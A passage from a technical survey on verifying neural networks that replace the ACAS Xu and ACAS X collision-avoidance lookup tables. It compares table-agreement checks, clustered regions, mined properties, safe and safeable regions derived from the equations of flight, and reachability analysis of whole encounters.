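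The guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. It would hold even for a network that always gave COC, provided the store held every state where the table advises something else. A more accurate network only makes the store smaller, which is why Christensen and colleagues spend most of their paper on layer sizes and training methods.

The method could still need too much memory at full scale. They estimate that a grid covering all the conditions in the ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion states per network. If 0.35% of those were wrong, as in HCAS, and each stored entry took 21 bytes (five four-byte inputs and one byte for the advisory), the store would need about 88 MB per network, or 3.5 GB for 40 networks. The newest flight management computers they cite have 512 MB of memory. The true error rate might be higher or lower than 0.35%, and further compression would help,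 but, as Christensen and colleagues also warn, the small HCAS figure is weak evidence about a certified system.

### What "100% correct" means

Both designs promise full agreement with the table, but they promise different things.

Christensen and colleagues guarantee the right advisory at every grid point. An aircraft's state almost never falls exactly on a grid point, so in flight their system rounds it to the nearest one before using the store or the network. The network therefore never receives an input between grid points, so its behavior there doesn't matter. The whole system behaves exactly like a table read at the nearest point.

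The rounding can be large. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, a 4.5-degree shift is about 785 feet sideways, more than the 500-foot radius of an NMAC.

The original ACAS Xu table reduces such errors by interpolating between scores, which can give a different advisory than rounding does. Suppose that the lowest score wins, and that COC scores 14 at 6,000 feet and 4 at 7,000, while a strong left scores 10 and 20. At 6,400 feet, interpolation gives COC a score of 10 and a strong left 14, so COC wins. Rounding to 6,000 feet makes the strong left win. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, warns that choosing the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions.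 A specification that refers to "the advisory that the table gives" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how to read the table between its entries.

Damour and colleagues avoid the rounding by running their network on the actual state, and their proof covers every point in a box. But the proof is loose wherever the table's advisory changes. Suppose the table advises a strong left at 6,000 feet and COC at both 5,000 and 7,000. The two boxes that meet at 6,000 feet both allow COC, so a network that gives COC throughout passes both checks, although it contradicts the table at 6,000 feet. A network could omit an alerting region one grid point wide in this way and still pass every box check, though the grid-point check would catch the omission.

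A check that accepts only the advisories at the corners can also make the opposite error and fail a network that imitates the interpolated table perfectly. Suppose a weak left scores 11 at both distances in the interpolation example. It doesn't have the lowest score at either grid point, but at 6,200 feet the interpolated scores are 12 for COC, 12 for a strong left and 11 for a weak left. The network would correctly choose the weak left there, and the check would reject it.

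Matching the table's advisories can also be insufficient. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others, which improved agreement but discarded the scores. ACAS Xu averages those scores, where lower is better, over several guesses about the intruder's position. If two guesses are equally likely, COC might score 4 and a strong left 5 under the first, while COC scores 20 and a strong left 2 under the second. The averages are 12 for COC and 3.5 for the strong left, so the turn is clearly better. With outputs of only 1 and 0, both advisories would average 0.5, and the system couldn't distinguish the near tie under the first guess from the emergency under the second. Losing the scores makes no difference for HCAS and VCAS, which use a single estimate.

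### Regions chosen from labelled data

A table can also supply properties without being the whole specification. If many neighbouring states share an advisory, the states between them should probably have it too. A program can find such groups, and a verifier can check each one.

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, did this for one ACAS Xu network, using 2,662,704 inputs whose correct advisories they knew. They grouped the inputs with k-means, a standard method that puts points into a chosen number of clusters by closeness. Wherever a cluster contained more than one advisory, they split it again, until each cluster had only one. This produced 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 single points. Each cluster then gave a property:

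for all x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, the network gives the cluster's advisory

where c is the centre of the cluster and r is the average distance of its members from c. Using the average distance instead of the maximum keeps the region away from the cluster's edge, where the right advisory may change.

They checked the 40 densest clusters, allowing 12 hours for each. The verifier proved 18 of them completely. For nine others it ruled out some wrong advisories and timed out on the rest, and for three it reached no result. It found counterexamples in six. (These add up to 36, and the paper doesn't account for the other four.)

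The network's developers then said they would take seriously only counterexamples with the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network got right. Two of the six clusters had no such counterexamples. The other four had valid ones, but the developers considered them borderline cases of little importance. In three of the four that the paper illustrates, the network turned the opposite way from the expected advisory. This may not be a serious error, since a left and a right turn can be equally good on the boundary between them.

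The proofs cover less than the word "cluster" implies. Reluplex could not handle straight-line distance, so Gopinath and colleagues had it check only the inputs whose five absolute differences from the centre add up to r or less. In five dimensions, this region has about 5% of the volume of the ball with the same radius. The 40 clusters were fewer than 1% of the total, and the team chose them for density, which has no obvious connection with danger.

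In a broader study, *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) worked on a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. The prototype's 50 networks matched their table in 94.4% of states. The researchers joined adjacent grid points with the same advisory and cut the resulting shapes into boxes, typically about 71,000 per network. They left out the five networks whose table always advises COC and sampled 36,375 of the remaining boxes, about 1%.

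When a box failed, they split it into four and tried again, stopping when the pieces were small. The result for each box is therefore the percentage of its volume that passed, which is more informative than a single pass or fail because one small failure doesn't make a large region count as failed. The median network gave the expected advisory in 99.66% of the volume tested. Of the 45 networks, 41 exceeded 95%, and the worst scored 67%.

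The median of 99.66% is higher than the 94.4% agreement reported for the same networks, probably because each box contains only points with the same advisory. The boxes therefore leave out the gaps where the advisory changes, and most of the disagreement is probably close to those gaps. Many boxes may also have no width in at least one input and so, like φ4, cover none of the volume. A box needs at least 32 grid points to have width in all five inputs, and the paper's figures imply an average of roughly 11 points per box.

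Leaving out the boundaries is reasonable if the aim is to find clear mistakes, since nobody can say exactly where the advisory should switch. But the switch from COC to a turn also marks the latest point at which the aircraft should act. With the boundaries left out, a network that alerted slightly too late everywhere could still do well on every region in either study.

### Properties read off the network itself

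In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) generate properties from the network's hidden units, without any outside judgement about the right advisory. A ReLU unit is *on* if its value is above zero and *off* if it is zero. An *activation pattern* lists which units are on and off. As long as every unit keeps its state, the network's scores are linear functions of its input, so the inputs that lead to a given advisory are easy to work out.

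For example, in the toy network from the beginning, the unit h₁ is on and h₂ is off at x = 4. For inputs with that pattern, the score for COC is x − 2.5, and TURN wins whenever this score is more than 0.2. The program can therefore output the property that TURN wins for all x above 2.7. This property is true and covers far more than the single input x = 4.

Starting from x = 2.6 gives the same pattern, but COC wins there, so the resulting property is that COC wins for all x between 2.5 and 2.7. This is also true, and a verifier would prove it at once. But it precisely describes part of the fault that Property B exposed. If an engineer made it a requirement, the fault would become specified behaviour, and a corrected network would fail that requirement.

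On a real ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues recorded the activation patterns for 384,221 inputs with known advisories, then used decision trees to find patterns that predicted the output. One pattern in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs with the advisory COC. From it they derived 3,600 properties of the input, and proved them all at about a minute each. They then fitted boxes inside the regions to make them readable, and experts on the system confirmed that some of the results were valid and new to them. One reads:

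- 31,900 ≤ ρ ≤ 37,976;
- 1.684 ≤ θ ≤ 2.5133;
- ψ = −2.83;
- 414.3 ≤ v_own ≤ 506.86;
- v_int = 300;
- required output: COC.

A property about an intruder six miles away and behind the ownship's left wing tests little, and this one also fixes two inputs at exact values. Another result concerns an intruder at exactly 499 feet, where the network should advise a strong left. Its printed range for θ runs from −0.314 to −3.14, with the larger number first, so no input satisfies it and the property is true of any network. Pasareanu, a co-author, repeats the range unchanged in her talk *SafeDNN*. In her slides, she calls the mined properties "specifications of functionality", which is fair if the phrase means a summary of what the network does. The experts have to judge whether the network *should* do it, and they can't review 3,600 boxes very carefully.

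Mined patterns are safer to use as intermediate steps in a proof. Suppose an engineer has already written the property "if A, then COC". The verifier can prove it in two parts, showing that A leads to a pattern in the fifth layer and that the pattern always leads to COC. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on the input region of φ1, with the stronger requirement that the network choose COC, and the proof took 7 minutes instead of 31. The pattern cannot make an error count as correct, because a person chose both A and the required output, and the pattern only shortens the calculation.

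An engineer could also give a language model the ACAS Xu standard and a set of accident reports, and ask it to propose properties, each an input region with a required advisory. Unlike mined patterns, these properties would come from outside the network, so a failure could reveal an error that the network and the table share. Verifiers are now fast enough to check thousands of them, but sorting out the failures would take much longer, because each one would raise the same question as φ2 did.

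### Errors that the table and the network share

The table is optimal only for the model that produced it. If that model assumes that intruders turn less sharply or pilots respond sooner than they really do, the table will sometimes give the wrong advice, and so will a network that agrees with it everywhere. A Safety Net preserves these errors, because wherever the network improves on the table, the verifier counts a disagreement and the store overrides the network.

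Such improvements may be real. In the 2016 simulations, the compressed network had fewer NMACs than its lookup table. Irfan and colleagues provide different evidence. They calculated all the positions that two aircraft could reach while the ownship follows its advisories, with the ownship flying at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142, and allowed small deviations in each aircraft's turn rate. The table below gives the horizontal separation they could prove when vertical separation is lost.

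| Tolerance in turn rate (degrees per second) | Lookup table | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 781 feet | 1,000 feet |
| 0.1 | 410 feet | 819 feet |
| 0.2 | 280 feet | 475 feet |

The networks disagreed with the table in more than 5% of states, yet had the larger proven margin in every row. At a tolerance of 0.1, the networks provably avoid an NMAC and the table does not. Forcing these networks to match the table would have lost that proof.

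The networks may not be safer than the table. The calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go, so each figure is a minimum, and the true separation may exceed that minimum by more for the table. When Irfan and colleagues started the aircraft at the same altitude with no tolerance, the table did slightly better, with 2,756 feet against 2,601. They also modelled strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second, although the advisory calls for 3. The results do show that disagreement with the table is a poor measure of danger, because a count of disagreements treats a turn that starts a second early the same as a turn towards the intruder.

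Data-driven regions have the same weakness. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath et al.) acknowledges that a cluster's label and the network's output can be the same advisory and still be wrong for some inputs, which it attributes to unrepresentative training data. In ACAS Xu, the labels can be wrong even when the data cover the whole grid, because every label comes from the same optimisation.

Defenders of table agreement argue, with good reason, that the network's verifier doesn't have to establish that the table is safe, because the standards committees have already examined that question, and ACAS Xa has come through their process. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA has accepted ACAS Xa, that Europe approved it in March 2025, and that it is replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. Proving that a network gives the same advisory as a validated table in every state, unlike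 proving any list of ten properties, shows that it has the same risk ratio and alert rate, so nobody has to repeat the simulations.

The reply works only if the network reproduces the system that people validated, including its interpolation and all later processing of the scores. The HCAS and VCAS tables are simplified research versions, so a network that agrees with them does not inherit that validation. In their certification argument, Damour and colleagues list the possible objection that conformity with standardised data may not be sufficient, and they answer it with simulations that compare the hybrid system with the real tables. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, basing their work on the draft industry standard of the time.

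Simulation can miss risks that don't arise in the simulated encounters, so the European analysts who validated ACAS Xa recommended monitoring it in service. An independent check of the table needs a standard that doesn't come from the same optimisation, such as the equations of flight. Researchers who checked an early ACAS X table against these equations found states in which following its advice could lead to an NMAC.

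## Deriving required advisories from the equations of flight

The equations of motion give the latest moment at which an advisory can still keep two aircraft apart. A property built around that moment matters because a network that violates it may allow a near mid-air collision (NMAC) that it could have prevented.

### The last moment for a climb

Most of this work concerns climbs and descents, the only advisories that ACAS X gives to airliners. Suppose two aircraft fly level toward each other at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second. The system advises the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. The designers of ACAS X assume that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (g/4), or about 8.05 feet per second squared.

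To avoid an NMAC, the ownship must be more than 100 feet above the intruder when the horizontal gap between them shrinks to 500 feet. It accelerates for 25 / 8.05 ≈ 3.11 seconds, gaining 25² / (2 · 8.05) ≈ 39 feet. It then climbs the other 61 feet at a steady 25 feet per second, which takes 2.45 seconds. The climb takes about 5.6 seconds, or 10.6 with the pilot's delay. The gap shrinks by about 8,400 feet in that time, so the advisory must come before the gap falls to 8,900 feet.

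The same steps with symbols give the general condition

r > r_p + r_v · (δ + h_p / v_lo + v_lo / (2 · a_lo))

where r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, δ the pilot's delay, v_lo the advised climb rate and a_lo the acceleration. The dimensions of an NMAC are r_p (500 feet) and h_p (100 feet). The formula applies to aircraft that start level at the same altitude, as long as the ownship reaches the advised rate before it has gained h_p.

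A property for a network must state the same condition in terms of the network's inputs. The natural candidate is VCAS (also called VerticalCAS), the simplified research system for climbs and descents. In VCAS, τ is the time until the aircraft lose *horizontal* separation, (r − r_p) / r_v, so the condition becomes τ > 10.6, without separate terms for distance and speed.

Aircraft at exactly the same altitude would give a region with no volume, like that of φ4, so the property needs some tolerance. Suppose it allows 20 feet of difference in altitude and 1 foot per second of vertical speed for each aircraft. In the worst case for a climb, the intruder is 20 feet above and rising while the ownship sinks, and the time needed goes up from 10.6 seconds to 12.2. The network runs once a second, so the property has to cover one second of τ:

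- −20 ≤ h ≤ 20, where h is the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's;
- both vertical speeds from −1 to 1 foot per second;
- 12.2 ≤ τ ≤ 13.2;
- previous advisory COC;
- required output: either the climb or the descent at 1,500 feet per minute has the highest score (in VCAS the highest score wins).

After COC, the network may also advise "do not climb" or "do not descend", but neither moves a level aircraft out of the way. This property applies while the pilot still has time to act, unlike φ3, which first applies less than a second before the aircraft pass.

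### Safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, extend this calculation to any combination of altitudes, distances and vertical speeds. They picture the NMAC zone as a flat cylinder, or puck, that moves with the ownship. For each advisory, they trace the path of an ownship that complies as weakly as the advisory allows, accelerating at exactly a_lo until it reaches exactly v_lo. They call this path the *nominal trajectory*. After an advisory to climb, every compliant ownship flies on or above it. An intruder that is below or to the side of the puck at every point of the nominal trajectory therefore cannot have an NMAC with an ownship that follows the advisory. The *safe region* of the advisory is the set of all states for which this is true. For a climb the condition is

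for all times t ≥ 0, |r − r_v · t| > r_p or h_n(t) − h > h_p

where h_n(t) is the height that the ownship has gained relative to the intruder after t seconds on the nominal trajectory.

The drawing makes the claim plausible, and a computer-checked proof confirms it. Jeannin and colleagues modeled the encounter as a small program in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. On each pass through the program's loop, the system either keeps its advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot then picks any acceleration that complies, and the aircraft fly on for any length of time. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for this logic, to prove that no NMAC occurs, however often the loop runs and whatever compliant acceleration the pilot picks. The proof uses induction to show that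 if the state is in the safe region at the start of a pass, it is still there at the end.

The condition above is easy to reason about but slow to check, because it covers infinitely many times t. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also derived the region's boundaries by hand, as a set of inequalities without t, and proved the two versions equivalent. A computer can evaluate the inequalities for billions of states.

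The method also handles aircraft that are not approaching head-on, provided both fly straight when seen from above. In that case, only the part of the puck that the intruder would cross matters. If the aircraft would pass with n feet of horizontal distance between them, the puck's effective radius shrinks from r_p to √(r_p² − n²). With n = 300 feet, for example, the effective radius is 400 feet.

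COC needs its own definition of safety because it requires no action from the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues count it as safe if some other advisory would still be safe one second later, when the system next runs. In the level encounter above, if the ownship stays level until the pilot responds, COC is safe until τ = 11.6 and the climb until τ = 10.6. The network has to alert in the second between those times.

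### Safeable regions

Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the designers of ACAS X, who objected that the safe regions were too strict. ACAS X often starts with COC or a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens it only if the danger grows. A mild first advisory would not prevent an NMAC if the pilot followed it indefinitely, but the pilot seldom has to follow it that long.

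In the level encounter, a network that violates the property above by waiting is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose it waits until τ = 9 and then advises the climb at 1,500 feet per minute. That advisory alone comes too late, since the climb needs 10.6 seconds. One second later, however, the system can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute. The designers assume that a pilot responds to a strengthened climb within three seconds and accelerates at g/3, so the ownship needs only 7.3 seconds and has eight. This works only if a pilot who is still reacting to the first advisory can respond to the second within three seconds, which is a strong assumption.

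In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test a climb advisory, they assume the pilot follows it for ε seconds. The ownship is then between the lowest path, which results from the weakest compliance, and the highest path, which results from the strongest. They apply the strongest available climb from the end of the lowest path and the strongest available descent from the end of the highest path. The climb advisory is safeable if either resulting path clears the intruder.

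Jeannin and colleagues proved that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs as long as every advisory is safeable, but they argued only informally that a safeable follow-up always exists. The program in the proof continues only if it finds an advisory that passes the test. If there is none, the program stops, and the theorem holds trivially because a stopped program has no NMAC. The original safe regions do not have this problem, because the system can always keep an advisory that is safe forever.

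### What the comparison with the ACAS X table found

Once each advisory's region is a set of inequalities, a program can easily check a lookup table. For every state in the table, it looks up the advisory and tests whether the state lies in that advisory's region. If not, it checks whether the state lies in any other advisory's region.

In their first comparison, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues tested 4,461,600 head-on states from the July 2014 version of the table. The advisory failed in 44,306 of them, about 1%. No advisory was safe in 11,524 of these states, but a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

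In one failure, the table's advisory creates a danger. The aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at 1,980. If both carry on, the ownship gains 660 feet, the intruder loses 500, and they pass with 560 feet of vertical separation. The table advises "do not climb". If the ownship levels off at once, it gains only about 68 feet and is 32 feet below the intruder when they meet. This is an NMAC unless a later advisory changes the ownship's path. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and set out to correct it in a later version.

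The later comparison covered all 648 billion combinations of values in the next version of the table and took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines. The researchers repeated it for 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and how far the pilot's acceleration might differ from the modeled value.

| | Safe regions | Safeable regions |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | 196 billion (previous advisory COC) | 648 billion |
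| Table's advisory fails, another would pass | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| No advisory passes | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

In test encounters built from many of the 15 billion "safe" failures, the full ACAS X system resolved many of them by changing its advisory later. The safeable failures are more worrying, since a later advisory may not be able to correct them. In one of these, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, both descending and closing slowly at 90 feet per second. An immediate advisory to climb would work, but the table's advisory is to maintain the ownship's descent of 2,000 feet per minute. Increasing the descent to 2,500 feet per minute, the strongest available, would not get the ownship clear, and by the time the pilot could reverse, it would be too late to climb.

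A state that passes is provably safe under the assumptions, but one that fails may also be safe, because the proved regions leave out some harmless states. The counts weight every grid point equally, so they do not show how often a real aircraft would be in a failing state. The program assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and tested only the grid points, not the interpolated states between them.

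The count of safeable failures also depends heavily on the assumptions. The lowest count, 32 million, and the highest, 899 million, come from runs with the same table and the same delays. In the low run, the pilot holds a steady vertical speed before responding and then accelerates exactly as modelled. In the high run, the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2 in the wrong direction during the delay and may exceed the modelled response by g/4.

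### Intruders that manoeuvre

All these results assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes that assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two players, without supposing that the intruder wants a collision. Even two pilots who both want to avoid a collision can choose manoeuvres that cancel out, for example if both climb.

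In the vertical version of the game, the ownship commits to an acceleration, and the intruder may then change its own as often as it likes, up to a limit c in either direction. The proof needs

a_max ≥ a_lo + c

where a_max is the greatest vertical acceleration the ownship can manage. The winning strategy is to accelerate at a_lo + c. Whatever the intruder does, the aircraft then separate with an acceleration of at least a_lo, as they did when the intruder flew straight. The safe region keeps its old shape, as long as everything is measured relative to the intruder. Some such bound is unavoidable, because an ownship cannot be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft.

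If the intruder can accelerate at g/4, the bound requires the ownship to accelerate at g/2, twice what the designers of ACAS X expect from a pilot after a first advisory. The strategy also requires the ownship to keep accelerating at c after it reaches the advised rate, in case the intruder is doing the same. Even if c is only g/8, ten seconds of this adds about 2,400 feet per minute to the climb rate, which few aircraft could sustain.

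The guarantee is also weaker because Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that *some* response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC, whereas Jeannin and colleagues proved that *every* such response does. A pilot who accelerates at g/4 complies with the advisory but does not follow the winning strategy, so the theorem does not guarantee that the pilot will avoid an NMAC if the intruder also climbs. An engineer who used these regions to write properties for a network would also have to change what the advisories require of pilots.

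In the horizontal version, the intruder controls the closing speed, which can take any value from zero to a limit v_max and change at any time. The intruder cannot turn round and chase the ownship. An advisory is safe only if it works for every closing speed in the range. In the level encounter, raising the limit from 800 to 1,000 feet per second moves the deadline for the climb from 8,900 feet to about 11,100 feet.

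### Straight boundaries for a network verifier

Checking a network against these regions requires a verifier. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checks the nine VCAS networks, one for each previous advisory, by searching for states in which the network's advisory is not safeable but another advisory is.

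The verifier was Reluplex, which accepts only regions with straight boundaries. An accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, so the edges of the safeable regions are curved. Julian and colleagues got round this in three steps:

1. They divided the ownship's vertical speeds into 100 ranges, each 2 feet per second wide, and used the worst speed in each range.
2. They replaced each curve with short straight lines, placed so that the new region contained every unsafeable state in the old one.
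3. They cut the region into narrow slices of τ, each with one straight line above and one below, and gave Reluplex one slice at a time.

The networks receive τ but not the closing speed, so the inputs do not determine how long the aircraft will stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Julian and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft stay within that distance indefinitely.

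All these changes enlarge the region Reluplex searches. If it finds no counterexample, there is none in the true region either, but a counterexample it finds may lie in the added margin. To see how much the straight lines mattered, the researchers ran another 143,048 queries with lines of different lengths, both inside and outside the curves, and the number of counterexamples hardly changed.

The main check took 11 hours and 42,032 queries, of which 3,957 (9.4%) returned a counterexample. In 2,605 of these, about two thirds, the network advised COC (clear of conflict). Its most common fault was therefore failing to issue an advisory, or ending one already in place, when the pilot needed it.

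Many of the other counterexamples come from a requirement that no network could meet. When an intruder is almost level with the ownship and very close in time, only a descent is safeable if the intruder is slightly above, and only a climb if it is slightly below. The two regions meet at a single point, so the network has to switch advisories at exactly that point. A trained network will always switch at a slightly different point, and each such error produces a counterexample.

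Julian and colleagues propose checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, a property they call *safeable2*. Near the boundary, the network could then switch advisories anywhere within a small zone. But this leaves out states with only one safeable advisory, where a wrong advisory does the most harm. An encounter could start in a state with two safeable advisories and move into a state with one, where the property no longer applies. Keeping the original guarantee would require proving that this never happens, or that the network still chooses correctly when it does. The researchers left for later work the consequences of safeable2 and the pilot's delay, which their check set to zero.

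### From a proved envelope to a network

Julian and colleagues derived their queries by hand for one system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, automate this step for any system that has a proof in the same logic. They start from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. For a car following another car, the envelope might always permit full braking and permit acceleration only when the gap is large enough. Researchers prove once that a controller that stays within the envelope never causes a crash. They also supply an *invariant*, a set of states that such a controller never leaves. The property for the network is then

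if the state is in the invariant, the network's action is one that the envelope permits

This is an open-loop property, but Teuber and colleagues prove that the envelope's guarantee holds for any network that meets the property, in encounters of any length. The proof about the envelope already covers the aircraft's motion, so the verifier does not need to analyze it again.

Their method, Mosaic, also avoids most of the trouble with curved boundaries. It first approximates the curves with straight lines, as Julian and colleagues did. When a verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic takes the surrounding patch of inputs on which the network is linear and checks it against the exact curves. This second check rules out false counterexamples caused by the approximation. For the network whose previous advisory was "do not climb", the approximation alone produced false counterexamples, and Mosaic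 needed the exact check to complete the proof.

For the VCAS networks, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions and considered only intruders in level flight. Two of the eight networks they checked, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", were safe, and each proof took less than half an hour. The other six were unsafe. Mosaic listed every patch of inputs on which they fail, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one example, the ownship has just received an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute when the network reverses it to a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

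The two positive results cover less than "safe" suggests. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too. More importantly, they checked only that advisories other than COC stayed within the envelope, so a network that always advised COC would have passed. COC accounted for two thirds of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found, and the eight networks don't include the one used after COC, which decides when to first alert. The results therefore show whether the networks give harmful advice when they alert, but not whether they alert in time.

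The envelope also requires each advisory to be safe forever, assuming the pilot responds immediately. Some of the failing regions may be like the 15 billion states in the ACAS X table where a later advisory could still restore safety, but the example does end in an NMAC.

Every method in this section depends on proofs that someone has to redo when the advisories or the model change. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, reduce this work with a technique that proves a changed part of a model can replace the old part, then carries the safety proof over to the new model. They used it to transfer the theorem for the ACAS X regions from the version with "for all times t" to the version with plain inequalities. This took 16 proof commands, while the original transfer took more than 200. The technique makes the proofs easier to maintain but doesn't change the regions.

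### Assumptions in place of advisories

The equations determine which advisory is right in each of millions of states, so nobody has to decide each one by hand. But people still have to choose the assumptions about pilots, intruders and sensors that the equations depend on. The table below returns to the level encounter and changes one assumption at a time. The distances were calculated from the same equations, not taken from the papers.

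| Assumption | Climb must be advised before |
|---|---|
| Original: five-second delay in level flight, intruder level, perfect sensing | 8,900 feet |
| Pilot responds at once | 4,900 feet |
| Intruder may be 100 feet higher than the sensors indicate | 12,100 feet |
| Intruder climbs steadily at 500 feet per minute | 13,200 feet |
| Pilot may accelerate downwards at g/3 during the delay | 24,300 feet |
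| Intruder climbs steadily at 1,500 feet per minute | a climb at 1,500 never works |

The figure of 24,300 feet comes from the worst case that Jeannin and colleagues allowed in their 2015 paper. In that case, the ownship accelerates downward at g/3 for five seconds, losing 134 feet and reaching a descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute, which it must then reverse. A pilot might do this if an advisory arrived just as a descent began, but a property based on that case would require an alert 30 seconds ahead in every level encounter, and pilots would consider most of those alerts a nuisance. Julian and Kochenderfer calculated whole encounters instead, but their results also depended on assumptions about how the aircraft move. They proved networks safe within set bounds on that motion and found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed the bounds.

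Choosing assumptions is still better than choosing advisories directly, because there are only a handful of assumptions and each can be checked by measurement. Simulator sessions can show how quickly pilots respond, and radar tracks can show how sharply intruders climb. By contrast, no measurement could have determined the exact distance in φ1.

The check is only partly independent of the lookup table, because Jeannin and colleagues took the five-second delay and the g/4 acceleration from the design of ACAS X. Checking advisories against the equations is a good way to find errors in the optimisation, the grid or the network, but it cannot show that the designers misjudged pilots. If real pilots respond more slowly than assumed, the table and the safe regions are both wrong in the same direction.

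These properties also don't limit needless alerts. A climb is safe when the intruder is ten miles away, so a network that always issued a climb advisory would satisfy many of them. Engineers still need a property like φ6, or a measured alert rate, to rule out such a network.

Finally, some states have no safe advisory. Jeannin and colleagues point out that if two aircraft are head-on at the same altitude and too close to manoeuvre, no advisory can prevent an NMAC. In the level encounter, even the strongest climb is too late once the aircraft are within about 6,400 feet. A property that required a safe advisory there would fail for every possible network, so researchers exclude these states, of which the ACAS X table has more than ten billion. The network must still give an advisory in them, and the optimisation tends to produce COC. Julian and colleagues did not want their system to stop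 alerting there, so when τ is below six seconds it uses the advisory for six seconds. This is sensible, but the safe and safeable regions do not justify it, because they only separate advisories that certainly work from all the rest. Choosing among advisories that may fail requires another measure, such as the probability of a collision or the likely distance between the aircraft as they pass.

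## Properties of whole encounters

Everyone involved wants the same property: from every permitted starting state, no NMAC ever occurs. Stating it requires a description of the whole encounter. Let sₖ be the state after k seconds and aₖ the advisory at that moment. Then

aₖ = the network's advisory for state sₖ, given the previous advisory aₖ₋₁

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ)

where f is a model of how both aircraft move in one second. The property is

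for all s₀ in I and all k ≥ 0, sₖ is not an NMAC

where I is the set of permitted starting states.

Open-loop properties alone cannot guarantee that an encounter ends without a collision, because they constrain only the advisory and not the aircraft dynamics f. Given identical advisories, an ownship that turns at 3 degrees per second may clear the intruder while one that turns at 1 degree per second does not. The safe regions avoid this limitation because they rely on a previously proved theorem about the aircraft's motion.

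The order of the advisories also matters. A network that keeps switching between left and right can give an acceptable advisory every second and still steer the ownship almost straight into the intruder.

### The reachability loop

Most proofs about whole encounters use *reachability analysis*, which follows a set of states through time instead of a single encounter. In their 2019 paper, Julian and Kochenderfer use this loop:

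1. Cut the state space into small boxes, called cells, and mark the cells in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each marked cell, use a verifier to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, use the equations of motion to calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft could reach one second later.
4. Mark all the cells that these boxes touch. They are the starting point for the next second.
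5. Repeat. If a marked cell contains an NMAC, the proof has failed. If the marked cells are the same as they were a second earlier, no new state can ever appear, and the network is safe for all time.

Suppose that in one cell the intruder is 40 to 60 feet above the ownship, the ownship's vertical speed is between −2 and 2 feet per second, and the network might advise either a descent or a climb. If the ownship accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared, the intruder will be 44 to 68 feet above it after a second of descent, or 32 to 56 feet above it after a second of climbing. The loop keeps both boxes for the whole cell, even if the network advises a climb in only one corner.

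The marked cells therefore always include some states that no real encounter could reach. The network is safe under the model if these cells contain no NMAC, and it may still be safe if they do.

### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

For the VerticalCAS networks, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed an intruder in level flight and used 653,600 cells. Finding the possible advisories took 52.5 million queries to ReluVal, a fast verifier, and 5.5 hours of processor time. They then varied how far the ownship's vertical acceleration could differ from the expected value.

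| Tolerance (feet per second squared) | Proven vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proven separation once the marked cells stop changing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 feet | 530 feet |
| 2 | 215 feet | 510 feet |
| 4 | 113 feet | 420 feet |
| 5 | 101 feet | 420 feet |
| 6 | 12 feet (no proof) | none |

The last column matters because an intruder flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the ownship would stay above or below it indefinitely. With no tolerance, the marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. A tolerance of 5 is generous, since it covers a pilot who accelerates at only g/4, the value ACAS X's designers expect.

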